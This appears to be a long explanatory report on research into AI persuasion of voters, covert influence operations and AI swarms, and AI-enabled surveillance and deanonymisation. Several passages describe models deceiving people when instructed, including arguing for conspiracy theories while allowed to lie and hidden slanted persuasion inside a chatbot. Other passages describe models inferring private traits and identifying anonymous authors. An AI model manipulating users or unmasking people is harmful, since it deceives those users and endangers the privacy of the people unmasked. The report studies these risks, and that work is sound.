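A study by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in national elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Waldron). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points.

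One plausible reason for the difference is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was also above 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people are likely to have had firm views. A shift in preference need not change a vote, though. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

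The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of political adverts in earlier experiments, but the comparison is rough because those experiments used different participants and settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, from two experiments that tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people in total. The experiments measured the share of people who supported a policy, so the results aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

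One policy was to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they took the result for a similar advert from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The advert's adjusted effect was 6 points, compared with almost 14 for AI.

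AI persuaded more people in each case, but it also had more of their attention. In the first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words, far more than a speaker can fit into a minute. For a campaign, the results show which method works better on someone who will sit through either, but many voters who will sit through an advert won't sit through a long political chat.

Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts. The instruction helped Anthropic's Claude models but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. They suspect that the *Science* result differed because it came from older models. In the conversations from their own study, persuasion was strongly linked to urging people to take a concrete step, but not clearly linked to citing sources and numbers. Urging action may not be what persuaded people, though, since a chatbot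 may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

Until recently, AI was no better than people at changing minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies, and Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI and human persuaders did about equally well in them on average. But newer models in live conversations have done better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The best human performers could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen crowd workers, who could earn a £10 bonus.

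| Persuader | Number | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, but none of them reliably beat the AI's average. The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. These were text conversations between strangers, which suit a fast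 writer. Canvassers usually work face to face, and this contest doesn't show whether they or the AI would be more persuasive in that setting.

AI can also influence what people do. In the same series of experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects of conversations on attitudes and on signatures were uncorrelated, so an attitude score is a poor guide to how someone will act.

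### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

The 2023 consensus paper warned of "customized" mass manipulation, which suggests that tailoring a message to its recipient makes it much more persuasive. The evidence for this is mixed, and the largest test found only a small advantage from tailoring.

Much of the case for a large advantage comes from an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 debated people after receiving demographic information about them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. If the odds started even, that would raise the chance of persuasion from 50% to 64%.

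The size of the effect depends on what the researchers compared GPT-4 with. *Successive Training Stages* describes the baseline as a persuader who had no personal data, while *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes it as human debaters. If it was human debaters, some of the 81.2% may come from GPT-4 being a better debater than the humans rather than from the personal data.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models that received information about the participant with models that did not. The information was the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in some tests also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. The study had enough participants for the researchers to be fairly sure that the gain was real but small.

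Other experiments comparing personalised messages with a good general one had similar results. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than general ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so an organisation with bad data might do better to send everyone the same message.

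Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different arguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Suppose half a town responds best to an argument about hospitals and the other half to one about mortgages. If each argument moves the half it suits by 10 points and the other half by 8, sending everyone the same argument gives an average of 9 points, and perfect tailoring gives 10. If each argument had no effect on the other half, tailoring would double the average from 5 points to 10. The *Science* results suggest that most political arguments are closer to the first case.

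Tailoring may make messages more persuasive on some issues. In an earlier experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues, messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy only when they were tailored, though even untailored messages shifted support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers measure. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* cites several studies in which people rated personalised messages as more persuasive, but people can rate a message highly without changing their minds. The phishing experiment by Francia and colleagues, described earlier, likewise measured how convincing workers found an email and what they said they would do.

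Conversation also makes the comparison harder, because people reveal a lot about themselves while they argue. If a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a tax because her shop is struggling, it can use that in its reply, even if the researchers gave it no data about her. In the *Nature* study, the chatbots tailored their arguments to participants' stated preferences. Because a model can personalise its replies in this way, giving it personal data beforehand may add little. Such data might matter more for a single message, which can't adapt to the reader's objections.

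These experiments mostly used personal data that fits in a questionnaire. A large platform may have records of someone's searches and purchases going back years, and the *Science* result doesn't show how much more persuasive those would make an AI. For now, there is good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but much less evidence that personal data makes it a lot more persuasive.

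### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that in the *Nature* study, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The follow-up on charitable giving, after about four and a half months, found no lasting effect from either.

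An effect that is still visible after months suggests that participants weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But anyone trying to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them.

### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

Researchers have also used AI to talk people out of false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A drop of that size would take someone from the middle of a group to believing the theory less strongly than about two thirds of its members.

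In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had AI talk with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Their confidence in these claims fell, most of all among those who had been most certain. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its replies to the facts of the person's claim or to the person's values. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports a lasting reduction in belief. Waldron recounts that conversations worked even when people thought they were talking with a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in a machine's authority.

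The same models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked with a model that argued against the theory, and others with one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and neither was consistently more persuasive. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and came away trusting AI more.

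But when the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections could also undo the damage. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

The difference in subject probably explains the apparent conflict between this and the *Science* finding that invented facts add nothing to persuasion. An advocate can find plenty of true facts for either side of a question about taxes, so lying adds little, but few true facts support a false conspiracy theory. Requiring accuracy should therefore protect people better against false beliefs than against one-sided political arguments. That protection depends on whoever runs the model, and someone using an open-weight model to spread a conspiracy theory is unlikely to insist on accuracy.

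### Persuasion or manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding this process by deceiving them. Bengio and colleagues' definition of manipulation, quoted at the start, is broader because it covers any influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding. A campaign that hid its identity but told only the truth might count as manipulative under their definition but not under Simon's.

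Neither definition depends on whether the attempt succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. A manipulative technique can fail, and a model can also change someone's mind honestly.

Most of the experiments above measure only how much people's views changed. In the *Science* and *Nature* studies, participants knew that they were talking with AI, and the researchers explained the purpose afterwards, which is much closer to persuasion than to manipulation. But being free to inspect the AI's reasons does little for someone who can't evaluate them. In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation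 between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Some of this arguably meets the broader definition of manipulation, even though the AI argued openly.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden influence more directly. In the study, 3,160 people used a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. For the first four weeks, it made no attempt to change their views of a universal basic income. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view of the policy whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly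 argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.49. If the answers had been votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted 1% of them, too few to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Although the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. But people who did see the arguments moved by only about 0.09 points, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. A short passage in an answer about household budgets can't contain the many claims that seem to make AI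 persuasive.

Velez and colleagues tested one issue and deliberately restrained their chatbot, so a determined company might achieve more, for example by training a model to persuade as well as instructing it to. But the company would have to avoid being caught, and users were more likely to call even the restrained chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

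## From experiments to the manipulation of whole populations

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to find an audience, keep it talking, and change people's minds enough to alter what they do, while others are telling them the opposite. An effect that looks large in an experiment can therefore have only a tiny effect on how people vote.

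### From a changed mind to a changed result

Suppose a share r of voters talk with a persuasive AI, and a share s of those people switch from one candidate to the other because of it. Then

share of votes that move = r × s

change in the winning margin = 2 × r × s

When voters switch candidates, the margin changes by twice the number who switch, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the AI talks to 5% of a million voters and 2% of those 50,000 people switch, 1,000 votes (0.1%) move and the lead changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If those 1,000 people stayed at home instead, the lead would change by only 1,000.

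A shift of 0.2 points would not change the outcome of most elections, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million.

Reaching 5% of voters would be hard. In the advert test described earlier, fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advert for a political chatbot talked to it. At that rate, a campaign would have to show every voter the advert nearly six times to get conversations with 5% of them, even if every viewing worked as well as the first. The effect of those conversations would also have to last until voting day. In the experiments, about a third of the effect on attitudes remained after a month. If the effect on votes fades at the same rate, conversations held a month before the election would shift the margin by about 0.07 points instead of 0.2.

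The calculation also assumes that no one is campaigning for the other side. If a rival campaign has an equally good chatbot and reaches as many people, the two will largely cancel out. A persuader therefore gains most from reaching people the other side can't reach, which is easiest for whoever controls the channel.

### Covert accounts and front organisations

People who don't control a channel have to get into one, usually by pretending to be somebody else. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated such operations had found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only around 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading was AI-generated, though this count can include only the AI content that somebody recognised.

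Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on the accounts it closes. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, on a group of operations it disrupted that year. Most had not reached large audiences of real people, and he didn't generally see them "getting more engagement because of their use of AI".

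OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts criticising American data centres. The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Another operation spread false claims that outsiders had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI placed it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far they spread beyond the accounts that started them. Most of the posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI has an interest in exposing these operations, because it relies on data centres and was the target of the false claims. That makes its finding that few people noticed them more believable.

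According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. But the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. From these reports, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The one refusal probably made little difference to that effort. The voting formula is also a poor guide to such an effort, because a campaign against dissidents can succeed without persuading anybody if its targets become too frightened or discouraged to speak.

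Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further. In the Russian one, operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person. They hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for. The operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, as Antoniuk explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

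The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone liked or answered them.

In both cases, real editors or employees lent the operation their credibility. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than the fake social media accounts. Some claims of success come from the operators' reports to superiors they had reason to impress, but OpenAI also investigated the impact.

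It is much less clear how much of this reach came from AI. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write those internal reports, and the centre's human staff produced much of its published research. OpenAI thought that AI had made some of the work easier, but that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Russia had already used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites in 2016. AI may well have let a small Iranian team keep seven fictional journalists active for over a year, which would have saved labour rather than created a new form of influence.

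OpenAI's reports also leave out groups that run open-weight models on their own machines, which careful groups are more likely to do. The published cases may therefore make covert operations look clumsier than they are.

### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a more serious form of covert influence, in which groups of AI agents work together while posing as separate people. Older automated accounts mostly repeated prewritten messages, but the agents in a swarm could keep up a character for months, reply to objections and adapt to how real people respond.

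Suppose 40 accounts regularly discuss a proposed wind farm on a town's online forum, and 15 of them are software that one operator runs to argue against it. The 25 real people may conclude that most of the town opposes the wind farm. Some will change their minds, and others will stop arguing because they think they are outnumbered. The software joins a conversation that people are already having, so the operator doesn't have to draw strangers into one with a chatbot. It can also make the other side harder to hear. A swarm could therefore in principle overcome two of the obstacles that make laboratory effects shrink in the outside world.

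The evidence for this is still mostly theoretical. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the impact is "not predetermined". More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still describes swarms as a plausible near-term development. It suggests that a shortage of training data in some languages may hold back fully autonomous operations there. The same shortage could make it harder for platforms to detect fakes in those languages.

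An effective swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases shouldn't reassure us much. But it would need accounts that platforms don't close and forums where people listen to newcomers, and known operations have often failed to secure these.

### Why more misinformation may not mean more believers

Sceptics argue that the influence of false stories was never limited by their supply. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this case in 2023 in *Misinformation reloaded?* The internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read. A small group of people consumed most of it, and they went looking for it, often because it suited what they already believed. If AI produces ten times as many false stories, they will compete for roughly the same readers.

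On this view, distributing content matters more than making it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) argued before that year's elections that the leading technological threat was the distribution of false and hateful content on social media, rather than its creation with AI. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that distribution often costs more than generation. They add that people in real life have more to lose from being wrong than participants in an experiment, and may hear competing views.

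The sceptics were mostly right about the 2024 elections. Linzer and Harper (2025) conclude in *Countdown to the Midterms* that generative AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared, but they warn against mistaking this for stability. Both the technology and the number of people using it have grown a great deal since.

One reply is that a chatbot can respond to a doubter's particular objections, while a false article mostly appeals to people who are already inclined to believe it. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, point to the *Nature* experiment on voters described earlier and expect cheap chatbots to give small campaigns a form of personal engagement that used to require large budgets and staff.

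This answers the argument about demand better than the argument about attention. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online adverts in the 2024 election cycle, according to Bailey and Torres, and a small campaign with an excellent chatbot still has to get people to talk to it. The company behind a popular assistant already has people talking to it. If a woman asks her usual assistant how a proposed tax would affect her shop, she supplies both the demand and the attention. The sceptics' case is therefore strong when applied to covert accounts but much weaker when applied to whoever controls the assistant.

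### When the assistant itself leans one way

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. About half of US adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter use them every day. If a quarter of voters used an assistant that favoured one candidate, and it caused 1% of them to switch to that candidate, the margin would move by 0.5 points. That is more than twice the effect in the earlier example, even though this assistant is half as persuasive.

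The 1% is a guess, though it matches the shift that Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks of hidden persuasion on basic income, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of an AI whose suggestions favoured one side. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points in five minutes, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant. One plausible reason is that they spent the whole time on the disputed subject and put the AI's suggestions into their own text, whereas most users in the longer experiment saw only brief passing remarks. A slant might therefore matter most when people use AI to write about politics, rather than to plan a household budget.

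An AI assistant can have a political slant that nobody intended. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to rate leading models' answers to political questions, and even Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. These ratings show how the answers looked to readers, but not whether the companies intended the slant or whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

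There is also evidence that someone inside an AI company can directly change what its assistant says. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the assistant's instructions, so a single edit was enough to alter what a widely used assistant told people about politics. The edit was so crude that users noticed almost at once, but a subtler one, such as an instruction to mention one party's failures slightly more often, could go unnoticed for much longer.

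Competition gives companies some reason not to manipulate their users. Participants in the eight-week experiment were less willing to keep using a chatbot that pushed a view on them, and users can usually switch to another chatbot. A government that decides which assistants its citizens may use doesn't face this pressure.

### What voters asked chatbots in 2026

An assistant can influence voters on a subject only if they ask about it or it finds a way to bring it up. Surveys before the US midterm elections of November 2026 give quite different figures for how many voters used AI in this way. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8% of adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for this purpose. In a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, described in Xinhua's *How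 AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

The wording probably explains much of the gap. The two higher figures count people who only planned to use AI, and the one-in-five figure covers AI in general rather than just chatbots. Many people also see AI answers without looking for them, in the summaries above search results. In the consultants' survey, about two in five voters had already received election details this way. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information.

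*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. Most of these asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. This leaves less room for open persuasion, but someone who asks only for facts about a candidate can still get a one-sided selection.

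Chatbots also make some mistakes about voting itself. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that their answers about eligibility and when, where and how to vote were generally right about 92% to 95% of the time. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Some models refused to answer questions about the election.

These errors are unintentional, so they aren't manipulation, but they suggest how hard it would be to spot a deliberate slant. A voter who can't tell that her assistant gave her the wrong registration deadline is unlikely to notice that it left out half of a candidate's record.

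### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in the midterms than two years earlier. Xinhua reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, though many didn't disclose the use of AI. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". The adverts were worth over $600,000 each on average, so campaigns still spend heavily on showing them even when AI makes the pictures cheaply.

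Shortly before the US midterms, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that all three countries were using AI for propaganda and that Russia had been the most aggressive around the vote. But it wasn't clear whether they were aiming their AI-planned campaigns at the elections themselves.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar accusation against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, in 2024.

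Even if every viewer had been a Texas voter, which is very unlikely, they would have made up about a tenth of a typical midterm electorate there. If 1% of them had switched their votes because of the video, the margin would have moved by about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody has measured how many viewers switched.

The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when testers asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes this to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but reliable information about it isn't. The group may not have been targeting chatbots, but the case shows how outsiders can gain some of the influence that normally belongs to an assistant's owner. Voters who asked about the accusation had probably heard it already, so the chatbots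 may have done more to confirm the rumour than to spread it.

Chatbots did better with older falsehoods. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that they consistently pushed back against familiar election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. This fits the Talarico case, because people have publicly rebutted the old theories for years, but nobody had yet rebutted the new video.

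American campaigns are also trying to influence AI assistants' answers. Xinhua describes a platform from a left-wing group that tracks how models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions, while a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite. Much of this may be no more sinister than trying to rank highly in a search engine, but someone promoting a lie could use the same methods.

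Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that rumours of election fraud were plentiful but caused no disruption offline. The rumours faded sharply after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Open Measures doesn't say how much of the material was AI-generated. Either way, the episode supports the sceptics, since a statement from a politician the audience trusted seems to have mattered more than the number of posts.

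After the midterms, Bengio and colleagues' description from February looks dated for campaign advertising, where AI is now common, but still seems about right for covert manipulation. Fewer people may have been in a position to notice such manipulation, though. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the vote. Nobody has shown that AI manipulation decided a race. This would be hard to detect from the results alone, because a shift of 0.2 points is much smaller than the ordinary error in the polls.

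## What AI adds to surveillance

Surveillance works just as well on people who don't know about it, whereas manipulation needs their attention. In the case of the woman who stopped at the edge of a demonstration, street cameras and her phone first recorded where she was. Somebody then linked those records to her name and interpreted them as showing that she had joined a protest. Months later, an official searched for her, found that conclusion and turned her down for a job.

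Collecting became cheap long before chatbots existed. Of the five stages, AI changes interpreting most, because it can read, listen to and watch material that nobody had time to review. Interpreting more material also makes linking and searching easier, and it gives organisations a reason to collect more. For instance, Just Security, an online publication on national security law, argues that AI could greatly expand the number of foreigners the US National Security Agency targets.

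### What it costs to follow someone

Before phones and cars could report their location, secretly following someone took a team. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what it would cost US federal agents to track one suspect for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cars with one agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
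| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The GPS device was about 770 times cheaper than the five cars, because agents only had to attach and remove it. Wages and phone companies' charges have changed since 2014, but hardly enough to close that gap.

These estimates leave out the cost of reviewing the data. A month of conversations takes much longer to review than a month of car journeys. If the police recorded four hours of a suspect's conversations a day for 28 days, listening to everything once would cost $5,600 at $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's figure for an agent's time.

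Those recordings would contain about a million words. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, can analyse 1,000 documents of about 750 words each for $27. At that price, analysing the suspect's million words would cost about $36. Transcription would cost extra, and a person would still have to check what the model found, but the police could afford to analyse the recordings of many more suspects.

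### From mass surveillance to mass spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses "surveillance" for recording what people do, such as where they go and what they buy, and "spying" for finding out what they say. He first drew this distinction in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023). His *AI and Spying* (2026) explains that phones and bank cards made mass surveillance possible by recording almost everybody automatically. Mass spying remained impractical because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

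Governments could already search messages for particular words, but a search for "strike" returns messages about baseball and misses those from workers who write about "the day off we discussed". A language model can use the rest of the conversation to tell which messages are about industrial action. It can also do this for old messages that have been stored, so people who were of no interest when they wrote something can come under suspicion later, when the government or its priorities have changed.

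Schneier's argument is mostly a forecast, but the searches of Enron's emails described earlier show that some of the capability exists. However, AI can only interpret data that someone has collected. If two people use well-designed encrypted messaging, a government has to get into one of their phones before a model can read their messages.

### What a model can infer from someone's writing

People reveal things about themselves without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about a junction where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual turn.

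Staab and colleagues tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for eight traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own judgement about 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human labour and 240 times as fast. The researchers had made their judgements by reading the same profiles, sometimes with the help of a web search, so the 85% covers only traits that a careful human reader could make out.

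Studies that asked the people themselves have had more mixed results. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated what AI had inferred about them from social media, giving an average score of 4.73 out of 5. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had two older models judge the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from their posts. The models' judgements correlated only weakly with the users' answers to a questionnaire, at 0.18 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which may explain part of the mismatch.

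A high accuracy figure can also be misleading. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude correctly guessed the race of a post's author 79% of the time, but always guessing "white" would have done as well, because 79% of the people in the study were white. Claude recognised 96% of the white authors and did little better than chance on everybody else.

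Models may also fill gaps in the evidence with guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models for this and treats it as a general problem rather than a fault in one company's training. Governments can usually look up someone's age or address, so they are more likely to want AI to infer things no register contains, such as loyalty or intentions. Wrong guesses about these are the hardest to disprove.

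### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Removing names from records never protected people very well. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and that four times and locations were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. These methods didn't need a language model, but they relied on structured data. People who posted under pseudonyms were fairly safe because identifying them took hours of skilled work.

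Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web access correctly identified 67% of the users. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), an intelligence-software executive said that models were "doing what a competent investigator would do". So AI mainly increases the number of people someone can afford to investigate.

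Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were much easier to identify than most because they hadn't been trying to hide. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much this matters. In invented interviews based on real people with public web pages, the best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. The models may have identified more, but nobody outside Anthropic had the correct answers to check against.

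A model can sometimes identify an anonymous author without searching the web. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The model named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, never-public peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

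The model can do this because it was trained on a great deal of these people's writing. A slightly older model, Claude Opus 5.5, failed on all 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. This kind of recognition may expose a prolific blogger who writes one anonymous complaint about her employer, but the woman at the demonstration is probably safe from it if she rarely posts anything.

AI can also identify people from data other than text, such as film ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents slightly altered fragments of each user's rating history and had them look for that user's record among 1,000 anonymous ones. Given eight ratings, the agents did about as well as a method experts had designed for the task. Given only two, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the expert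 method.

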